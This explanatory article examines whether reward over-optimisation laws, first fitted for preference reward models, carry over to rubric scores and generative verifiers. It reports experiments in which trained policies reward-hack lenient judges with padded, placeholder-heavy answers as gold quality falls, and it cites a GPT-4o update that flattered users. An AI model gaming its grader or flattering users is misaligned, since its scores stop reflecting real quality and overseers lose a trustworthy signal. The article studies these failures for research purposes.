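# Do over-optimisation laws hold for rubric scores and generative verifiers used as rewards?

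## What are rubric scores and generative verifiers, and what does it mean to over-optimise them?

Over-optimisation is a failure in language model training in which the score that training maximises keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) writes answers, a grader gives them scores (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can often grade arithmetic or code by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, so developers use a second language model as the grader. A rubric score combines that model's verdicts on a list of written criteria. A generative verifier is a language model that judges an answer by producing tokens (the word-pieces that make up its output), such as "Yes" or "No".

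The best-known measurements of over-optimisation are for an older type of grader, the preference reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against such models and fitted formulas to the resulting over-optimisation. Rubric scores and generative verifiers work differently, so the formulas may not apply to them.

### Proxy reward, gold score and reward hacking

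Every learned grader makes mistakes, so the score that training or selection maximises is only a proxy reward. Checking whether the answers really improve requires a gold score, which is the best available independent measure of true quality and is never used as the training reward.

Experiments differ in what they count as gold. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human opinion, because enough human labels would have cost too much. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school mathematics problems with known answers and counted correct solutions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had three frontier models from different families re-mark the answers, and they describe this panel as a stronger reference and not as ground truth. The panel applied the same rubric as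 the training judge, the language model whose verdicts supply the reward, so its scores expose wrong verdicts but not criteria that the rubric lacks. To find missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges rate the answers without any rubric.

Gao and colleagues tie over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets higher scores from the grader even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track the true goal. Lambert's main example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it. Users' thumbs-up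 and thumbs-down ratings had supplied part of the reward, and the update had looked good in offline tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Reward hacking is a wider term than over-optimisation. It means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the grader's errors or omissions, whether or not there was real improvement first. Many papers treat the two terms as synonyms, but Wang does not. In Wang's runs, the judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy on unseen problems showed no detectable gain, so Wang states that they do not measure over-optimisation in Gao's sense.

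### How hard is the policy pushing?

To draw a curve of quality against optimisation, one needs a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. The usual choice is KL divergence, which gives in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy produces answer y, and π(y) for the same probability after training. Then

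KL = average of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π.

When the KL divergence is zero, the two policies are identical. At 1 nat, the trained policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were before training.

Best-of-n optimises against the grader without any training. The policy writes n answers, and the system keeps the one the grader scores highest. Gao and colleagues compute its KL divergence from the starting policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the distribution of selected answers stays fairly close to the starting policy even when n is very large. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence for a comparable effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare one optimisation method with another. A policy can also change in ways unrelated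 to the reward, which increases KL divergence without changing either score.

Many of the newer experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. An answer's value therefore depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The standard version also includes a KL divergence penalty to keep the policy near a reference model, but Wang's runs omit it.

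### Preference reward models

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people prefer, and then gives any new answer a single score. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it is a language model with an extra output for that score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Only the difference between the two matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore had to shift each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they could compare models. The score has no fixed maximum, and a developer can't tell from it why one answer beat another.

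### Rubric aggregates

With a rubric, the reasons come first. Someone, or some model, writes down what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a judge checks an answer against each item. The rubric aggregate is the one score that results, usually a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define it for k criteria as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

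where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

Suppose a user with a sore throat and a mild fever asks whether to take antibiotics. An invented rubric with one criterion of each type might produce these verdicts on an answer that names a single warning sign:

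| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Names at least two warning signs that call for a doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a way to ease the pain | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending leftover antibiotics | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The reward is 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. If the judge wrongly counts the single warning sign as two, the reward rises to 1.00 even though the answer is no better. If the answer also recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, a judge that makes no mistakes still gives it 0.76, because no criterion mentions doses. Wrong verdicts and missing criteria both leave room for reward hacking, and a better judge fixes only the wrong verdicts.

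GRPO can magnify a small error of this kind. Suppose three answers in a group of four get a reward of 0.76 and the fourth gets an undeserved 1.00. After normalisation, the three have values of about −0.6 and the fourth has +1.7. These values would be the same if the judge had instead made its error on the optional criterion, which has a weight of 0.3, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The weights determine which answer scores highest when criteria favour different answers, but they do little to reduce the effect of an error that is the only difference within a group.

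Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in the last row of the table, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues allow negative weights. For example, a negatively weighted criterion might read "recommends leftover antibiotics", and an answer that doesn't meet it earns the absolute value of the weight. The two methods are arithmetically equivalent, and the score stays between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled. The developer then doesn't have to choose weights, but can't see how the judge combined the criteria.

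Rubrics of this sort were first used to test models. HealthBench, for example, is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations that uses criteria written by physicians. Rubrics are now also used as rewards, both for questions without checkable answers and for some that have them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that supplement answer-checking in mathematics, where checking only the final answer ignores the quality of the reasoning.

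### Generative verifiers

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, started from the observation that a language model with a numerical output attached no longer uses its ability to write. Their verifier receives a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". A language model always assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the verifier's score is the probability of "Yes":

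score = p(Yes | problem, solution, question).

Zhang and colleagues trained a generative verifier on correct solutions followed by "Yes" and incorrect ones followed by "No". If the verifier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a solution, that solution scores 0.9. This score is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

In a second version the verifier writes out a step-by-step check before it answers, and the score becomes

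score = p(Yes | problem, solution, written check, question).

The generative verifier samples its written check at random, so two runs on the same solution can give different scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the score over 32 checks. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, and the proposed solution charges $8 for the pair instead of the correct $16. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a number, gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier's written check identified that the solution had overlooked the word "each", and its averaged score was 0.0015.

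In both versions, the verifier scores answers without seeing a reference answer. It was trained on accurate checks that a language model wrote using reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues applied the scores only in best-of-n and left reinforcement learning to future work, but that extension would be simple because GRPO requires only a number for each answer, and a score between 0 and 1 is enough.

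Wang took that step with judges that had no special training as verifiers. Each judge is given the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and it replies without writing out any reasoning. Let G be the judge's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". The logistic function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns G into p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). Wang's reward is σ(aG + b), where a and b are constants fitted on answers from the policies before training.

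A verifier can also be given a reference answer to compare with the response. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave their verifier the prompt, an expert's answer and the last line of the policy's response, and had it output 1 for a match or 0 for none, again without written reasoning. The reward can be that digit or a soft score: if the verifier outputs 1 with probability 0.9, the reward is 0.9, and if it outputs 0 with probability 0.8, the reward is 0.2. Comparing a response with a known answer is usually easier than judging it unaided, which Su and colleagues liken to finding the first mistake in an argument. Without a reference, a wrong solution only has to look right to the verifier, which gives the policy more to exploit. A reference can also be combined with a written check by adding it to the verifier's input in Zhang's second formula.

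### Differences that could matter

Unlike preference scores, rubric aggregates and "Yes" probabilities are capped at 1. Once every answer in a group reaches that cap, the normalised rewards are all zero and the prompt provides no further training signal for GRPO. The proxy curve must flatten at the cap, regardless of how the gold score changes.

The graders also differ in how they are made. Gao and colleagues could vary a preference reward model's training set of comparisons and its number of parameters, and measure the effect of each. A judge that is only prompted has no such training set. Its behaviour depends on the underlying model, the wording of the prompt and, for a rubric, the criteria. Generative verifiers can be fine-tuned or only prompted, and *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares the two.

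A rubric also gives several verdicts, whereas a preference model gives one number and a verifier one judgement. With four pass/fail criteria, there are 16 possible combinations of verdicts. A policy can earn passes one criterion at a time, and some criteria may be much easier to fake than others.

For graders that give verdicts, a natural measure of weakness is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers or unmet criteria that the judge accepts. Published rates are not directly comparable because they use different denominators. Wang counts accepted wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, after setting the acceptance threshold so that 80% of correct answers pass at the start. Mahmoud and colleagues' rates add up to 100% with the judge's missed criteria and its agreement with the panel, so they are shares of all verdicts and are lower for the same judge.

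### Three claims inside one law

An over-optimisation law is a fitted formula that gives the gold score from the amount of optimisation, with coefficients that can be predicted from properties of the grader. The claim that such a law holds for rubric scores or generative verifiers combines three claims that can fail separately.

Over-optimisation can mean that quality rises and then falls. Testing for this requires gold scores at many points in a run, and those scores must rise before they fall. A gold score that falls from the start or levels off doesn't show this pattern, though a fall from the start is evidence of a bad reward. Papers often describe over-optimisation more loosely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which proposes a newer law for reward models built from preference data, says that performance can "plateau or degrade"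 and uses "reward hacking" as another name for over-optimisation.

Saying that the curve follows a known formula is a much stronger claim than saying that it rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues give one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, both in terms of the square root of KL divergence. A formula with two adjustable coefficients will fit many such curves after the fact, so the fair test is to fit it to the early part of a curve and check whether it predicts the later part.

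The laws would be most useful in practice if their coefficients could be predicted from the grader. Gao and colleagues found that, for preference reward models, the coefficients change smoothly with the number of parameters. We can't assume that the size of a prompted judge plays the same role, since the wording of a rubric may matter as much. The "scaling laws" that Singhi and colleagues derive for generative verifiers don't help predict the coefficients, because they concern how to divide computing power between writing solutions and checking them.

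If the gold score rises and then falls but follows no reliable formula, a developer has to keep measuring it to notice the peak. With a reliable formula, the developer could predict the peak from a few early measurements. If the formula's coefficients were also predictable, the developer could estimate the peak before training begins.

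## What law was found for preference reward models?

Gao and colleagues found evidence for all three claims in preference reward models. Other researchers later saw the same rise and fall with different models and training methods. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law with a term for the amount of comparison data. That term is hard to apply to a judge that has no training comparisons.

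### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Human judges would have needed to make many comparisons for each point on an over-optimisation curve, because neighbouring points differ only slightly in quality. The gold model scored pairs of answers from the policy, and the answer with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 artificial comparisons this way, held back 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

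The policy in most runs had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human-written demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised it against the proxies using either best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, or reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restrains how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. In the main runs they added no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

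The published curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

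The gold model also supplied the training labels, so the experiment shows how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels. Human labels can also misstate what people want, and Gao and colleagues call the absence of this error from their experiment the main limitation of their work.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, has a short derivation. Take all the answers the policy might give to a prompt and rank them by proxy score. Let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 answers must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

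KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u for the best of n answers is −1/n.

This derivation treats the ranking as continuous, so it assumes that the policy never gives the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n picks the better output every time, it is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate as long as n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound in a different way and also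 gives bounds for other measures of divergence.

Long free-form answers rarely repeat, so the correction matters little for the 2022 curves. It can matter for judges that give many answers the same score, because ties have the same effect as repeats. If a judge passes half of the answers and fails the rest, and the system picks at random among those that pass, best-of-n can never move the policy more than 0.69 nats. Plotting such a judge's results against the usual formula will overstate the amount of optimisation.

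In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues explained that they chose KL divergence as the measure mostly because earlier work had used it. They take its square root, d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes.

### The two formulas and their peaks

With R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

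R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is the rate at which that gain shrinks as the policy moves away. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gain at d = 1. Each method has its own values of α and β, which also depend on the reward model.

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n formula is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

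d = α/(2β), with height R = α²/(4β).

(One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The slope of the reinforcement learning formula is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with height R = β × exp(α/β − 1),

or β times the distance of the peak.

The coefficients in these two examples are invented. For best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 standard deviations when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about n = 148. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79 when d = e^1.5 = 4.48, which is about 20 nats. The table follows both curves past their peaks.

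| Method | Amount of optimisation | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-n | n = 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 (peak) |
| Best-of-n | n = 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-n | n = 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | early in the run | 5.0 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| Reinforcement learning | at the peak | 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.79 (peak) |
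| Reinforcement learning | past the peak | 60.0 | 7.75 | 1.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | all gains lost | 148.4 | 12.18 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes early. Ten samples give more than four-fifths of the best gain that best-of-n can reach, and reinforcement learning has about 85% of its best gain at a quarter of the KL divergence where that gain peaks. In this example, best-of-n would need about 24 million samples per prompt to lose the whole gain, whereas a reinforcement learning run can reach high KL divergence just by continuing.

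The location of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the coefficients because it depends exponentially on their ratio. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 7.4. The same 25% increase in β in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 4 nats to 2.6. A developer who wants to predict where to stop a reinforcement learning run therefore needs precise estimates of α and β. Whatever the coefficients, every reinforcement learning curve has the same shape after rescaling. If x is the distance as a fraction of the peak distance, each curve equals its peak height times x(1 − ln x), which allows a comparison with curves from other graders.

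### How well the formulas were tested

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula still predicted the results well when they later extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the prediction with the later part, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

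The reinforcement learning formula also probably fails near d = 0, as Gao and colleagues accept. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which can't be right for a real policy. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which has a finite slope, but this extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, which adds a third coefficient, but the best-fitting exponents were so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway. The logarithm is therefore an empirical choice without a derivation.

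The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold score. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but neither a straight line nor the formulas for the gold score predicted its later values well. Developers therefore lack a reliable forecast of the one quantity visible throughout training.

Even so, part of the curve has a plausible explanation. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for favourable noise. If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A falling gold score requires some other kind of error, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For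 example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers. On this account, β mostly measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers.

### What changed the coefficients

To compare reward model sizes, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients were approximately linear in the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so they fixed it and let only β vary. β fell as the reward model grew in both methods. With α fixed, a lower β means that the gold score in reinforcement learning peaks at a higher value and further from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to estimate the best gold score for a given size of reward model.

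More comparison data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed a less regular trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693 on this task. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

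Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for how a much stronger policy would behave. Gao and colleagues expected that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warn that the law may stop holding once models can.

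They also used the formula to ask what would happen if developers replaced the reward model during training with one trained on fresh comparisons. If the run covers distance d in k equal stages, and α and β stay the same, the predicted gain becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the worked example, one replacement halfway to d = 4.48 would raise the predicted gain at that point from 1.79 to 3.03. This is a calculation that the paper did not test. The formula must fail when the stages become very short, because it predicts unlimited gains from ever more frequent replacement.

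### What a KL penalty did

A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score. It affected quality only by making the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

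Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall in gold score with public models. They used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion and a gold model of 7 billion. They also reversed 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With these noisy labels, a KL penalty weight of 0.2 removed over-optimisation in PPO but clearly lowered the final gold score. If the penalty only stops the policy early, some weight should stop it near its peak with little loss in gold score. Coste and colleagues may have tried too few weights to find it, or the penalty may do more harm than early stopping in their setting. A KL penalty is therefore not guaranteed to help with preference rewards, and its effect on rubric rewards has to be measured separately.

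### Training on preferences without a reward model

By 2024 many developers had stopped training a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold score.

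The win rates rose and fell with KL divergence in much the same way. Many runs did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest one, trained with IPO, showed little or no over-optimisation. The similarity is limited to the shape of the quality curve, because these algorithms have no separate proxy score that could rise while quality falls.

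The evidence that the formula carried over is weaker. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results from Rafailov and colleagues therefore give good support for d as the horizontal axis but almost no support for one formula over the other. Both curves rise and then bend over, so they are hard to tell apart when the points near the peak are noisy, and the same difficulty will arise with any other grader.

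### A law for the amount of comparison data

Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, the best achievable gain grows as

√min(ln M, K).

While K is below roughly ln M, the gain grows as √K, which equals d. This matches the nearly straight start of the best-of-n curve. Once K exceeds that level, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, so increasing K further brings no more gain.

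The proof assumes a large pool of possible answers whose gold scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The starting policy does not depend on the scores, and the trained policy depends on them only through the results of M comparisons. Two separate limits then apply.

The limit that K places on the gain comes from a standard inequality relating an average under one distribution to the KL divergence from another. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

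The limit from M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one brings an average gain of zero. At best, the policy can find the highest-scoring compared answer that suits the prompt, and on average at most 2pM of the compared answers do. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and the exact version of the argument gives a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). This limit holds alongside the other one, so the smaller of the two applies.

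Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of the set. The policy then picks the best answer from a random subset of up to about e^K of them. For large M and K, this comes within a factor of √2 of the bound.

Because of the logarithm, the data limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by 12%, to 4.7σ.

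Unlike the 2022 formulas, this law gives the best gain that a given amount of data and KL divergence can support, and it levels off where a measured curve would turn down. In the proof, the proxy is the expected gold score given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the gold score on average. Real reward models are not so well calibrated. The law can be used to estimate how high the peak might be and how much KL divergence to allow, but not how the gold score falls after the peak.

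### How well the data term fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a public reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each, giving 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

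For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because ln M alone explained 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √ln M plotted against ln M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels were noise-free.

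Other features of the design also limit what we can conclude from the fit. Each increase in M also added new prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested only one other method, which reweights the same sampled answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. They didn't train a policy or use human labels, and they leave both to future work.

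### Why a prompted judge has no M

A prompted judge has no training comparisons, so M is zero and the bound becomes σ√(2 ln 1) = 0. This would mean that optimising against the judge could never improve the answers, which is false for a judge that can distinguish good answers from bad. The bound fails here because its proof assumes that all information about quality comes from the M comparisons, whereas a prompted judge gets its information from other sources.

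One could define an effective M as the number of comparisons that would produce an equally good preference reward model, but finding it would require measuring the judge's performance under optimisation, which the law was supposed to predict. The number of criteria in a rubric can't replace M either, because an extra criterion may repeat the others or catch the one error that matters. For generative verifiers with their own training data, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, the number of labelled solutions is a more natural candidate, and a developer could vary it and look for a trend. But those labels mark single solutions as right or wrong, so neither the counting argument nor the fitted coefficients would transfer unchanged.

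The derivation of the limit from K, σ√(2K), doesn't involve the grader, so under the same assumptions about gold scores, the limit applies to rubric judges and verifiers as well as to preference reward models. But it rises for as long as K does, so it can't be used to predict where the gold score will peak.

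## Does quality rise and then fall when a model is trained on a rubric score?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 trained a policy on rubrics and tracked both the training judge's score and a gold score. When the training judge was an inexpensive model, the gold score usually rose, peaked and then fell while the judge's own score kept climbing. The fall ranged from barely visible to about a third of the peak. In the one experiment that also tried a much more accurate judge, the gold score rose and then stayed roughly level.

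### A cheap judge checked by a stronger one

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest curves. Its main subject is a remedy that randomly leaves criteria out of the reward, but the figures below all come from comparison runs in which each model was trained on the ordinary rubric reward. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The medical and science prompts came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics that average almost 30 criteria each.

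The training judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, the policy answered test prompts, and both GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers. Claude's marks served as the gold score. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for marking every training answer. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 of HealthBench's more difficult prompts, and the science test was 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The policy had not seen these prompts or their rubrics in training.

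With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two medical scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was down to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then dropped 21.5 points, to about 46%. The smaller models followed the same course:

| Policy | Test | Peak gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 | Mean gap between judges, steps 400–600 |
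|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| 4B | Medical | 27.9% | 23.2% | 46.9 points |
| 1.7B | Medical | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.0 points |
| 8B | Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| 4B | Science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.6 points |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.1 points |

The largest model lost the smallest share of its peak score. Its late average was 10% below its peak in medicine and 25% below in science, compared with 17–18% and 32–34% for the two smaller models. Each figure comes from a single run. The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy readings, so even a flat curve would show a small drop from its peak to its late average. This could account for part of the falls in medicine, which are only 3 to 5 points, but not for the falls in science.

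A gold judge can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is always too strict lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. A judge that became stricter as the policy's style changed could alter the shape, and they accept that the scores alone can't rule this out. The answers themselves give some independent support for a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which meet criteria about structure but contain little information. On science, every late answer reached the length limit. An answer cut off there can miss criteria just because it is unfinished, so the size of the science collapse may depend partly on the limit.

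When GPT-4o-mini and Claude disagreed about a criterion, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient judge. At step 600, it accepted 87.7% of the positively weighted medical criteria for the largest model, and Claude accepted 48.7%. Of these criteria, 41.5% were passed by GPT-4o-mini but failed by Claude, and only 2.5% were passed by Claude but failed by GPT-4o-mini. On science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. One would expect this pattern if training reinforces answers that the judge wrongly passes and discourages answers that it wrongly fails.

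### Changing only the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the judge's accuracy matters by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub rubrics with a weak judge and with a strong one, keeping other settings the same. To choose the judges, they collected the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts and compared each candidate judge's verdicts on those answers with the majority vote of their panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The error columns give shares of all verdicts.

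| Candidate judge | Agrees: medical | Agrees: science | Wrongly accepts: medical | Wrongly accepts: science | Wrongly rejects: medical | Wrongly rejects: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
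| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as the strong one. Before training, GPT-4o-mini made medical errors in both directions, at rates of 10.3% and 6.8%. Training therefore probably caused the lopsided errors that Yang and colleagues found at step 600, although the two experiments used different policies and reference judges.

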